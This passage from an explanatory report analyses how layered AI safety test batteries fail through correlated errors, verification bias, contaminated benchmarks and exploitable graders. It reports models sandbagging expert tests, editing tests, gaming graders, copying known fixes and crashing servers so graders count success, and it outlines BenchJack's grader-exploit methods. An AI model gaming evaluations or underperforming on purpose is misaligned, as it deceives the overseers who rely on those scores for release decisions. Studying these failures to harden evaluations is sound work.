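Here m₁ is the miss rate of the screen, m₂ is the miss rate of the expert test among unsafe models that have already passed the screen, and m₃ is the miss rate of the alignment test among unsafe models that have passed both. We define m₂ and m₃ this way because an unsafe model that passes one test may be unusually likely to pass the others.

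For now, we assume that the tests err independently, meaning that an unsafe model's result on one test doesn't affect its chance of passing the next. Medical researchers often assume this too. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that the assumption simplifies the mathematics, and that manufacturers don't usually report how different tests' results depend on each other.

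If the miss rates are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and each test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the expected numbers are as follows.

| Stage | Unsafe checkpoints left | Safe checkpoints left | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| After the screen | 24 | 19 | 56% |
| After the expert test | 4.8 | 18.05 | 21% |
| After a sound alignment test | 0.48 | 17.15 | 3% |
| After a corrupted alignment test | 3.84 | 17.15 | 18% |

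With sound tests, the developer can expect 0.48 false clearances per batch, or about one every two batches. In the last row, the alignment test's miss rate rises from 0.1 to 0.8, perhaps because the developer trained Heron against the same judge that grades the test. Expected false clearances then rise to 3.84 per batch, and the unsafe share of cleared models rises from about 3% to 18%.

That 18% is close to the 21% the developer would get without any alignment test. Under stop-on-fail, even a late test that works badly can't bring back a checkpoint that an earlier test stopped, so the earlier gates limit the damage. But a developer with no alignment test would know it had no alignment evidence, whereas this one thinks only 3% of its cleared models are unsafe.

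The earlier gates help only if they can detect the same problem. The example treats safety as one property that all three tests measure imperfectly, which makes the battery look better than it would if the tests measured different properties. If ten of the checkpoints deceived their supervisors but knew very little about viruses, the screen and the expert test would pass them as often as they pass safe models, so about nine would reach the alignment test. A sound alignment test would pass about one of the nine, and the corrupted test would pass about seven.

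Faults can also make a test too strict. If a missing program caused the alignment test to fail half of the safe checkpoints rather than 5%, about 9 instead of 17 of the 20 would clear. The developer would lose safe models but would not release any more unsafe ones.

The formula also assumes that each checkpoint gets one attempt at each test. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) shows that running a noisy evaluator repeatedly gives a bad candidate more chances to pass by luck.

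#### Does it matter which test comes last?

The order of the tests makes no difference to the final verdict. A checkpoint has to pass all three, and multiplying the miss rates in another order gives the same answer. (This wouldn't hold if the developer retrained the model between tests, or if taking one test affected the result of another.)

The order of the tests does affect how much testing is needed. Only about 23 checkpoints take the alignment test if the screen comes first, compared with all 100 if the alignment test comes first. Developers therefore have a good reason to run the slowest and most thorough test last, which is why late errors tend to be serious.

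If one test at a time is corrupted so that its miss rate rises to 0.8, the expected number of false clearances is 1.28 for the screen, 1.92 for the expert test, and 3.84 for the alignment test. Corrupting the alignment test multiplies false clearances by eight because it previously missed only 10% of unsafe models. The increase is smaller for the screen, which already missed 30%.

### Stop-on-clear can end up worse than no late test

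Under stop-on-clear, models that pass the screen go straight to release, so if the screen flags 70% of dangerous models, the whole battery can catch at most 70% of them.

*Time for a diagnostic sea-change* gives the formula for two medical tests in this arrangement. The pair's sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, is the product of the two tests' sensitivities. If the biologists recognise 90% of the dangerous models they see, the battery detects 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, of all dangerous models. If a fault cuts the biologists' success rate to 20%, the battery detects 14%.

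Out of 100 dangerous models, the screen flags 70 and misses 30. Good biologists confirm 63 of the 70 and wrongly dismiss 7. If the models sandbag and the biologists confirm only 14, wrongly dismissing the other 56, then 86 dangerous models clear the battery. Without the biologists, the developer could have acted on all 70 alarms.

| Stopping rule | Detection with a sound late test | With a corrupted late test | With no late test |
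|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-on-fail, three tests | 99.4% | 95.2% | 94% |
| Stop-on-clear, two tests | 63% | 14% | 70% |

The two batteries contain different tests, so their starting points aren't comparable, and each corrupted result should instead be compared with having no late test. A corrupted late test is still slightly better than no late test under stop-on-fail, but much worse under stop-on-clear, where it overrides an early test that was working.

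Even a sound late test lowers detection from 70% to 63%, but it also reduces false alarms. Suppose the screen flags 20% of harmless models, and the biologists correctly clear nine out of ten of those. The share of harmless models that end up with a false alarm then falls from 20% to 2%. If nearly all of a developer's models are harmless, that may be worth a small loss of detection, but the developer has to be fairly sure that the late test works. Medicine has the same problem. Fanshawe and colleagues describe early work on test sequences which suggested that an extra test makes the whole sequence worse for some combinations of accuracy, disease prevalence and dependence between tests.

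### When the tests miss the same models

The tests' errors are probably not independent. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests have positive dependence, meaning that their results agree more often than they would by chance, the second is less sensitive among patients whom the first test called negative. In a stop-on-fail chain, the later test is there to find the cases that the first test missed.

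Fanshawe and colleagues cite a study in which patients took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test found nine of the ten cancers. If the errors had been independent, the two tests together should have found 99%. But the second test missed the same patient as the first, so the pair still found nine out of ten. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%), but the example shows how a repeated test could add less than its accuracy suggests.

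With complete overlap in the Heron example, every unsafe checkpoint that passes the alignment test would also pass the other two. The expected number of false clearances would rise from 0.48 to 8, even though each test's miss rate would be unchanged. That is more than twice the effect of corrupting the alignment test. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that ten safety techniques that always fail together give no more protection than one. It argues that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it is less reliable by itself.

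#### Pollanen's model

Most batteries probably fall somewhere between complete independence and complete overlap. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculates what happens in between. His model gives each candidate a hidden number, θ, which it keeps for the whole battery. For an unacceptable candidate, θ represents how well its flaw hides from the tests. For an acceptable one, it represents how clearly the tests recognise its quality. The candidate also gets a new random number, ε, for each test. Both numbers come from a standard bell curve, and the candidate's hidden score on a test is

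S = √ρ × θ + √(1 − ρ) × ε

The candidate passes a test if its hidden score, S, is above a cutoff. Pollanen sets different cutoffs for acceptable and unacceptable candidates to give each test its chosen miss rate and false-alarm rate. The correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in hidden scores that comes from θ. When ρ is zero, a candidate's results on different tests are independent, but when ρ is close to one, an unacceptable candidate that passes one test will pass nearly all of them.

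Pollanen gives every test a miss rate of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and assumes 1,000 unacceptable candidates for every 10 acceptable ones. He asks how many tests a candidate must pass before the developer can be 99% confident it is acceptable. Because the pool is so unbalanced, the battery must pass unacceptable candidates at no more than about one ten-thousandth of the rate at which it passes acceptable ones.

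If the tests are independent, each extra test multiplies the ratio between those two rates by 0.3/0.95, or roughly 0.32, so eight tests bring the ratio just below 1/10,000. The number of tests needed to reach that level grows very quickly as the tests become more correlated.

| Correlation (ρ) | Tests needed for 99% | Acceptable candidates that pass them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
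| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

A flawed candidate that has passed many correlated tests is likely to have a high θ, so it will probably pass the next one too. The developer therefore learns less from each extra test, while good candidates still fail occasionally. With 5,182 tests, the developer can trust nearly every candidate that passes them all, but it rejects nine in ten good ones.

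With 20 independent tests, a developer could require a candidate to pass only 15 and still meet the 99% target while keeping nearly all of the good candidates. At a correlation of 0.3, even requiring all 20 achieves only 86%.

#### What happens if the developer guesses wrong

Pollanen also works through a smaller case with 500 checkpoints, 10 of them acceptable, and 12 tests with the same error rates as before. The team requires each checkpoint to pass every test and assumes a correlation of 0.2. If that assumption holds, the team should expect 93.7% of clearances to be acceptable and 0.4 false releases. Reaching a 99% target would take 22 tests.

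If the correlation is really 0.4, only 61.6% of clearances are acceptable and the expected number of false releases is 4.3. The team would release about seven good checkpoints and four bad ones while believing it had probably released no bad ones. Raising the acceptable share of clearances to 99% would now take 216 tests.

The wrong guess lowers the reliability of a clearance by 32 percentage points, while letting checkpoints fail one of the 12 tests, with the correlation still at 0.2, would lower it by about 15. A team could therefore argue at length about how strict the gate should be and overlook a bigger source of error.

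These are all model calculations. Pollanen didn't measure the correlation in any real release process, and his model assumes that every test has the same error rates and that a single hidden factor causes all the dependence between tests. A real battery may have several partly separate sources of shared error, such as tests that reuse the same data. A virology quiz, several weeks with biologists and a set of simulated office tasks may well share fewer sources of error than 12 similar benchmarks do.

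#### Shared errors in practice

There is better evidence of shared errors among the language models that developers use as automatic judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine such judges and found that together they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine gave the wrong answer on 51 of 1,000 items, which should have happened less than once if their errors had been independent.

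*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) suggests that a developer can't easily solve this by picking judges that differ from each other. Its main panel of ten judges gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

Both results are a reason to be suspicious of a battery that uses similar judges at several stages, but neither gives a value for Pollanen's ρ. The judges marked individual answers, whereas Pollanen's tests pass or fail whole models, and the measures of correlation also differ. Pollanen also cautions that a single "effective number" of tests generally can't describe both kinds of error at once.

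Contamination may create this kind of dependence. Suppose the same judge marks both the expert test and the alignment test, and the developer has trained Heron to satisfy that judge. If both miss rates rise to 0.8, the expected number of false clearances is 80 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 15. Nearly half of the cleared checkpoints would then be unsafe, compared with 18% when only the alignment test fails.

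### Proving that a gate works

Pollanen describes a way to check a gate without relying on his model of hidden scores. The developer collects candidates it already knows to be acceptable or unacceptable, runs them through the whole battery and counts how many of each clear. Standard statistical bounds on these counts give the highest plausible rate of clearing unacceptable candidates and the lowest plausible rate of clearing acceptable ones. Combining these rates with the proportion of acceptable candidates in the pool gives a guaranteed minimum for the reliability of a clearance.

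The developer can try several gates, such as "pass all 12" and "pass at least 11", and then choose one, provided it fixed the shortlist in advance and made the bounds strict enough to cover every gate on the list. It also has to set the tests and their limits without looking at these results.

The difficulty is getting enough data. For a 99% target, a shortlist of 20 gates and the same pool of 100 unacceptable candidates to each acceptable one, Pollanen calculates that the developer would need about 221,000 known unacceptable candidates, and the gate would have to reject every one. This figure applies if the developer has already shown that the gate keeps at least 30% of good candidates. If it could show only 9.7%, the number would rise to about 682,000.

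An easier target requires much less testing. Suppose Heron's pool has four unsafe checkpoints for each safe one, and the developer wants 95% confidence that at least 95% of clearances are safe. Suppose also that it considers only one gate and has already shown that this gate clears at least 80% of safe models. By the same method, the developer would need to test about 350 known unsafe models without clearing any. That is still a lot for an expert test that takes several weeks, and 350 checkpoints from the same training run wouldn't count because they are too alike to be independent evidence.

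The certificate applies only if the labelled candidates are representative of the models that the gate will evaluate later, and contamination can make them unrepresentative. If a test's answers leak after the developer has certified the gate, the old models' scores are still valid, but the score of a new model trained on the leaked answers isn't. The calculation would then give false confidence about the new model, even though it remains correct for the old ones.

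### Why a broken late test is hard to notice

Models that stop early have no late results. In the Heron example, 77 of the 100 checkpoints drop out before the alignment test, and most of these are unsafe. Testing those unsafe checkpoints would have shown whether the alignment test could still detect an unsafe model.

About 23 checkpoints take the alignment test. About 18 of them pass if the test works, and about 21 pass if its miss rate has risen to 0.8. A developer could easily overlook a difference of three, or might even take it as a sign that training had improved. The change would be much harder to miss if all 100 checkpoints had taken the test, because the number passing would have risen from 27 to 83.

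Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010) study this problem in cancer screening. In *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, they examine trials in which women have an MRI scan if mammography finds no cancer. This is a stop-on-fail design because an alarm from either test counts as a positive result. In their example, mammography detects 69% of cancers, MRI detects 86%, and both tests miss the same 9%.

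Out of 1,000 cancers, mammography finds 690 and misses 310. MRI finds 220 of these, or 71%, which is lower than its usual 86% because the two tests tend to miss the same cancers. The remaining 90 are discovered only if the woman has surgery for another reason, which happens in one in ten cases in this example, so the researchers learn of only 9. They count 220 successes out of 229 known cancers and conclude that MRI detects 96%.

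The correct figure for the chain formula is 71%, but the trial would report 96%. In one real trial that Ringham and colleagues cite, both screening tests missed 81 of 335 cancers, and a year of ordinary follow-up missed them too. The investigators found them only because they had planned a further follow-up period.

An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. If an unsafe model passes every test, the developer will count it as safe until something goes wrong in use. The battery's record will therefore look better if nobody searches for the unsafe models it missed.

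#### Missing results under stop-on-clear

Under stop-on-clear, the missing results are those of the models that looked harmless. In medicine, this is called partial verification, where only some patients have the definitive test, depending on their first test result. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose blood level of a protein called PSA is above some limit, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer.

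*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only patients with a positive first result have the definitive test, researchers will overestimate the first test's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it detects, and underestimate its specificity, the share of healthy people whom it correctly calls negative. Heron's developer would have the same problem. The screen would seem never to miss a dangerous model, because the biologists would confirm only those it had flagged.

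A corrupted expert test can also weaken the early screen. If the biologists confirm only 14 of the 70 dangerous models, the other 56 look like false alarms, and the developer may decide that the screen is too sensitive and raise its limit to save the biologists' time. The screen would then miss even more of the dangerous models.

### Harmful candidates that never took the right test

A study of coding assistants shows how a gated battery can have a perfect record against harmful candidates without testing for harm. Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, presents a tool that decides which written instructions a developer should give to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some instructions are "rules", which load automatically when the agent reads certain files, and others are "skills", which the agent can choose to open.

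Cortex tests each new instruction in two stages. The first is a quick screen in which the agent tries tasks it has been failing, with and without the new instruction. If the instruction doesn't help, or the agent never uses it, Cortex normally stops testing and discards it. The second stage is the main protection against harm. The agent runs every valid task, including those it already does well, and Cortex rejects the instruction if it makes the agent noticeably worse at any of them.

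Giampieri used Claude Haiku 4.5 to put 29 instructions with known answers through the process. Twenty were useless, five were harmful because they contradicted the project's coding conventions, and four were good. Cortex kept two of the good ones and none of the others.

Cortex kept none of the five harmful instructions, but it did not reject any of them for being harmful. Two were skills that the agent never opened, so Cortex rejected them as unused. The other three were rules that did load, but they got no verdict. The agent mostly failed the screen's tasks even without these rules, so there were few passing results that the rules could turn into failures. In one case, a harmful rule did make the agent fail a task that it had passed without the rule. Cortex still reached no verdict, because none of the tasks in that screen could have shown an improvement, and its scoring program calls for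 a repeat in such cases.

None of the harmful instructions reached the second stage, so the count of harmful instructions kept would have been zero even if that stage's check for harm had been completely broken. Giampieri states that the experiment did not test harm. Elsewhere in the study, two of the five instructions that Cortex rejected had failed the second stage's checks for instructions that make a task worse. But those two were ordinary candidates that Giampieri had not planted with a known answer.

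The screen also rejected two good skills because the agent never opened them. This is the opposite error, and later tests cannot correct it because a rejected candidate never reaches them.

These were instructions for a coding agent in a small artificial project, and "harmful" meant only breaking a coding convention. An AI safety battery could behave differently, but any battery can produce the same kind of record if its early stages remove the bad candidates for unrelated reasons. Someone has to give the late test a bad candidate to learn whether it works.

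#### Testing some of the models that stopped

One remedy from medicine is to give the definitive test to a random sample of the people who wouldn't normally get it. *Questioning causality on sex, gender and COVID-19* (2021) recommends this, with some caution, for cases where testing everyone would be unethical, impractical or too expensive.

Heron's developer could pick ten of the 77 checkpoints that stopped early and give them the alignment test anyway. Nearly all of them would be unsafe. If the tests err independently, a sound alignment test should fail about nine of the ten, while the corrupted one would fail about two. Ten extra tests could expose a fault that is almost invisible in the ordinary results. The developer could run them while piloting the gate, before any release depends on it.

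A sample is less informative under stop-on-clear if dangerous models are rare. If one in a hundred models that pass the screen is dangerous, ten random deep tests have only about a 10% chance of including at least one, so the developer would learn little about the screen from finding none. It would do better to add some models it already knows are dangerous.

Statisticians can also try to correct for the missing results. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe several methods, and the right choice depends partly on why the results are missing. But these methods need enough known errors. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports a simulation study in which correction methods fell short when there were few false negatives. AI developers are likely to have few known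 false negatives, because they put relatively few models through a full battery and may not know of any dangerous model that their screen has missed.

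## Leaked answers and breakable graders in capability benchmarks

Coding benchmarks are among the easiest capability tests to audit because their tasks and graders are usually public. In 2026, auditors found leaked answers in some widely used benchmarks. In others, they found graders that would give full marks to an agent that had done no work. Developers mostly use automated benchmarks like these as early screens, so a wrong score can determine whether a model reaches a late-stage test.

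### How a coding benchmark entered a safety rating

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix. A program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen to check that the bug is gone and everything else still works.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to replace SWE-bench, an older benchmark that made models look weaker than they were. For the new version, 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the old problems, with three checking each (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). OpenAI discarded any problem in which at least one of the three found a serious fault, removing 68% of those reviewed. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new benchmark, compared with 16% on the old one. The new set had a larger share of easy problems, but scores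 also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so bad grading had probably lowered the model's earlier score considerably.

The underestimate mattered for safety because OpenAI used SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework. The first version of the framework rated models from Low to Critical in several categories, and SWE-bench was one of several tests for a Medium rating in "Model Autonomy", the ability to act without human help.

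OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* (2025) reports that o3-mini was the first model to reach Medium for autonomy. OpenAI attributed the rating in particular to the model's SWE-bench Verified result. o3-mini scored 61% with OpenAI's internal tools (in a test of a slightly different version of the model) and 39% with a simpler public set-up, in which the older o1 scored 48%. The choice of tools therefore affected the score more than the choice of model.

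The Medium rating didn't stop the release, because OpenAI's rule at the time allowed it to deploy a model rated Medium or below once safeguards were in place. The important boundary was therefore between Medium and High. The evidence against a High rating came from harder tests. In one, o3-mini scored 0% at reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI suspected that the model was confused about the format of its tools, because it kept trying to call one that didn't exist.

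If so, a score that partly reflected a formatting problem helped keep the model's rating low enough for release. The rating may well have been right anyway, since o3-mini also did worse than the older o1-preview in machine-learning competitions. But the example shows how a faulty capability test can favour release.

OpenAI also corrected an error that inflated o3-mini's score. An automatic grader had passed the model on some longer tasks, but staff who read every passing run found that it had left major parts undone. In several runs, for example, it had loaded an easier model than the one the task named. OpenAI did not count these passes. Reading the passing runs can only lower a capability score, so someone also has to read the failed runs to find a score that is too low.

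The benchmark's formal role later shrank. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy as a research category rather than a tracked category with formal thresholds. OpenAI's March 2026 safety document *GPT-5.4 Thinking* lists two other benchmarks, Monorepo-Bench and MLE-Bench, under AI self-improvement.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they found.

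They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one test required a function name that the bug report never mentioned, so it failed correct fixes that used another name. In 26 others, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The remaining seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the full 500. If a model without inside knowledge fails all of them, it can score at most about 84%, three points above the best score at the time, which leaves little room to measure honest improvement.

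Contamination, by contrast, raised scores. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen the problems, which came from public code. It later noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem statement did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter.

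To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the description, correct fix and tests for every problem, and it had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details it could have learned only in training. A judge model graded how much each answer revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

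All three models reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the problem description for at least some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a problem's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the description and the fix. OpenAI published examples but didn't report how many problems each model had memorised, so nobody can use the audit to subtract the effect of memorisation from a score.

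The two faults also make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that isn't in the description, a model that remembers the original fix has a large advantage over one that only understands the bug. Once models can solve nearly all the sound problems, further gains depend increasingly on how much a model remembers. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

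#### The replacement had faults too

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers, five per task, put the number at 249.

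Some tests were again too strict, while others checked too little and accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers named too little checking as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. By these counts, only 482 to 531 tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have guessed what the strict tests required or remembered the answers, or the tests may have missed gaps in its work.

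The other 445 tasks did not get the closer review because the filter did not flag them. The audit was therefore itself a stop-on-clear battery, and the true number of broken tasks may be higher.

### Leaked reports and wrong answers in EVMbench

EVMbench measures how well AI agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money according to fixed rules. OpenAI released it with Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, on 18 February 2026. It contains 120 vulnerabilities from 40 security audits, most of them from public contests in 2024 and 2025.

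Two weeks later, OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, published a review of the benchmark. As evidence of contamination, it compared the models' training cutoffs with the dates of the contest reports. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had training data up to May 2025, and GPT-5.2 up to August 2025, so all three had probably seen many of the reports. EVMbench's designers had switched off web access during the test, which stops agents from looking up reports but doesn't remove them from the training data. They had also added a marker string so that developers could filter the benchmark out of future training data, but this came too late for reports that were already public.

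This is weaker evidence than a model reciting an answer, because OpenZeppelin showed that the models could have learned the reports but did not test whether they had.

OpenZeppelin also checked the answers, concentrating on audits from after August 2025 because the models were least likely to have memorised those. It concluded that at least four vulnerabilities labelled "high severity" don't exist. In one, a trader could supposedly cancel the same order twice and get two refunds. But the first cancellation erases the trader's address from the order, and the contract refuses to cancel an order without one. Another supposed attack needs a subtraction to go below zero, which the contract's programming language blocks automatically.

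An agent loses marks for correctly finding no flaw in these contracts and gains them for repeating the mistaken report. If every item counts equally, four wrong reference answers out of 120 can change a score by at most 3.3 percentage points. This could reorder closely matched models, as OpenZeppelin warns, but it wouldn't make a weak model look dangerous. OpenZeppelin reviewed only part of the data and doesn't say how much, so the overall error rate is unknown.

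The four errors are also in the newest items. A developer who kept only those items to avoid contamination would have a larger share of wrong answers.

OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing AI security tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But it gives its reasoning for each of the four, which other specialists can check against the code. Its review includes no response from OpenAI or Paradigm and doesn't connect EVMbench to any release decision.

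### Graders that gave full marks for no work

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed how little some graders check. They built an agent to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks and ran it on eight well-known agent benchmarks. The agent solved none of the tasks, but *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that it scored 100% on five of the benchmarks and roughly 100% on a sixth. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistance, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use.

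The following month, the same group published a larger audit, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). It describes BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to find flaws in benchmarks. BenchJack first identifies where the grader relies on information that the tested agent can influence. It then searches for known types of flaw and builds a demonstration to measure how high a score they allow. The demonstration must use the benchmark's official entry point and only the information and actions available to a model during a real test. BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks and found 219 flaws.

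Many of the flaws came from too much trust in the agent. Some benchmarks let the agent and the grader share a computing environment, so the agent could change the grader's inputs. Some ran the agent's submission as code on the grading side, or accepted test results that the agent could alter. Others left the correct answers within reach or gave the agent permissions the task didn't require.

Other flaws were in the marking. For example, some graders checked only for a keyword or a condition that was easy to meet. When the grader is a language model, text in the answer can lead it to give a better mark.

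These experiments show that the graders can be exploited, but they don't measure how often ordinary models do it. At least one model, IQuest-Coder-V1, did so on a large scale. Its reported score on SWE-bench was 81.4%, but Wang and colleagues note that it got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' own history. If it had failed those tasks instead, it would have scored about 61%.

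Many of the flaws are fixable. In repeated rounds, Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to attack four of the better-designed benchmarks and repair the weaknesses it found. The share of tasks that BenchJack could cheat on fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and on two benchmarks it reached zero within three rounds. However, BenchJack both guided the repairs and checked for remaining flaws, so a different attacker might still find some.

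OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that rejected correct solutions, but Wang and colleagues also misdescribe it as finding tests that incorrect solutions could pass. In a dangerous-capability test, rejecting correct solutions makes a model look safer, whereas accepting incorrect ones makes it look more dangerous.

### How often models cheat in practice

Government testers have found much lower rates of successful cheating. Hamin and Edelman report on a search of CAISI's past test records, and all their figures are lower bounds. On SWE-bench Verified, models succeeded by looking up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of the records and by gaming the grader in 0.2%. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, they succeeded by finding answers online in 0.3%. The highest rate was 4.8%, on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where an agent is supposed to exploit a specific software flaw.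 Some agents instead crashed the target server by flooding it, and the grader counted the crash as a success.

Such averages can hide a larger effect on a single model. The 0.2% figure for grader gaming came from five tasks, all of which CAISI attributed to o4-mini. Those five were 1% of that model's 498 tasks, and the other four models had none. The CVE-Bench results covered only 15 tasks, so one bad task could change a model's score by almost seven percentage points. Several models had found loopholes in the same few tasks.

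Attempts were also much more common than successes. Every model tried at least once to guess an answer on Cybench, and none succeeded. Some models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which didn't help because the grader restores the original tests before scoring. The rates are therefore low partly because the graders were hard to exploit.

Other testers have seen far more cheating where it was easier. Buntz cites METR's finding in 2025 that models exploited the scoring in every attempt at certain research tasks where they could see the scoring function. A rate from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to another. (METR's later measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol is a more serious case of the same problem.)

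### How reliable is contamination detection?

Testers need different methods for answers that a model learned in training and answers that it finds during a test. CAISI points out that if a benchmark is newer than the model, its answers can't have been in the training data, but the model can still find them during the test.

A recited answer is strong evidence that the answer was in the training data, because a model is very unlikely to produce a programmer's comment word for word by chance. Failure to recite is weaker evidence that the answer was absent, because a model may retain enough of a fix to reproduce it while working on the code without being able to quote it on request. OpenAI also questioned only models without extended reasoning, and it acknowledged that they probably differed considerably in ability.

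The method seems able to distinguish between benchmarks. When OpenAI used it on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder leaks, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But OpenAI gives no error rate for the method. To estimate one, researchers could train two copies of a small model, one with the benchmark in its training data and one without, and count how often the questioning distinguishes them.

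Success on a nearly impossible task is a useful warning, as it was for GPT-5.2, but it can't reveal leaks of ordinary tasks that a model might solve anyway. Comparing dates is the easiest method but the least specific, because it only identifies items a model might have seen.

When a model finds answers during a test, the transcript often contains evidence of it. CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used language models as reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that each reviewer got a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark under review, with examples, and a category for anything unexpected. People then confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. This makes false accusations unlikely, but CAISI warns that its reviewers may have missed some cases.

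Wang and colleagues are more pessimistic. They cite several studies in which cheating detectors were easy to fool, including one that found them far from reliable even in controlled comparisons. They argue for repairing a benchmark before anyone runs a model on it, and they built their tool to do this. Such repairs would remove many opportunities to cheat during a test, but fixing a grader doesn't stop a model from using answers it has already memorised.

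### When an inflated score hides a real gain

Leaked answers on a dangerous-capability test tend to cause false alarms, so if the gate has a fixed limit, contamination mostly costs money rather than endangering anyone. Contamination can be dangerous if the gate compares a new model with an older one, as the EU Code's lighter route does, because the old model's score may be inflated too.

Suppose a model has seen a share L of a benchmark's items and passes all of them. It passes a share p of the remaining items through real ability, so

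score = L + (1 − L) × p

Heron's real pass rate is 60% and its predecessor's is 40%. The developer sends Heron to the biologists only if it scores at least 15 percentage points higher than its predecessor. Contamination can change whether Heron meets that threshold.

| Items leaked to the old model | Items leaked to Heron | Old model's score | Heron's score | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
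| None | None | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| 30% | 30% | 58% | 72% | 14 points |
| 30% | None | 58% | 60% | 2 points |
| None | 30% | 40% | 72% | 32 points |

With no leaks, Heron goes on to the biologists for further testing. If the same 30% of items leaked to both models, both get those items right, and only the other 70% can show a difference between them. The measured gain then falls to 14 points, and testing ends early. Problems that neither model can pass, such as the faulty ones in SWE-bench Verified, reduce the measured gain in the same way.

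The gain nearly disappears if the answers leaked only to the old model. This could happen if the developer removed the benchmark from Heron's training data but kept using the old model's published score. In that case, more careful data handling would make the gate less safe. The developer could avoid this by testing both models on fresh items, as OpenAI did when it compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on recently disclosed browser flaws.

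In the last row, only Heron has seen the answers, and its gain looks larger than it is. This may be the more common case, because newer models usually have more recent training data. Contamination would then lead to unnecessary testing more often than to a missed danger, but a developer can't assume this without checking both models.

The risk depends on how the gate measures progress. Before 2026, Anthropic's check used effective compute and months of improvement. Leaked answers would affect these measures less directly than they would affect a benchmark score. When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, it wanted to run evaluations often enough to catch "any non-trivial capability change", but contamination can hide such changes.

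Random noise makes small gains even harder to judge. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A developer who requires a gain of a few points may be acting on a difference that is partly due to chance.

The contaminated-baseline problem has been argued for but not observed in these audits, none of which documents a gate that ended testing early because an old model's score was inflated. The closest example is the slowdown on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score rose by six points in six months, while the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The periods differ, and SWE-Bench Pro had more room for improvement and many broken tasks. Still, a developer who used only SWE-bench Verified to decide whether a new model needed closer testing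 could easily have concluded that little had changed.

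## METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

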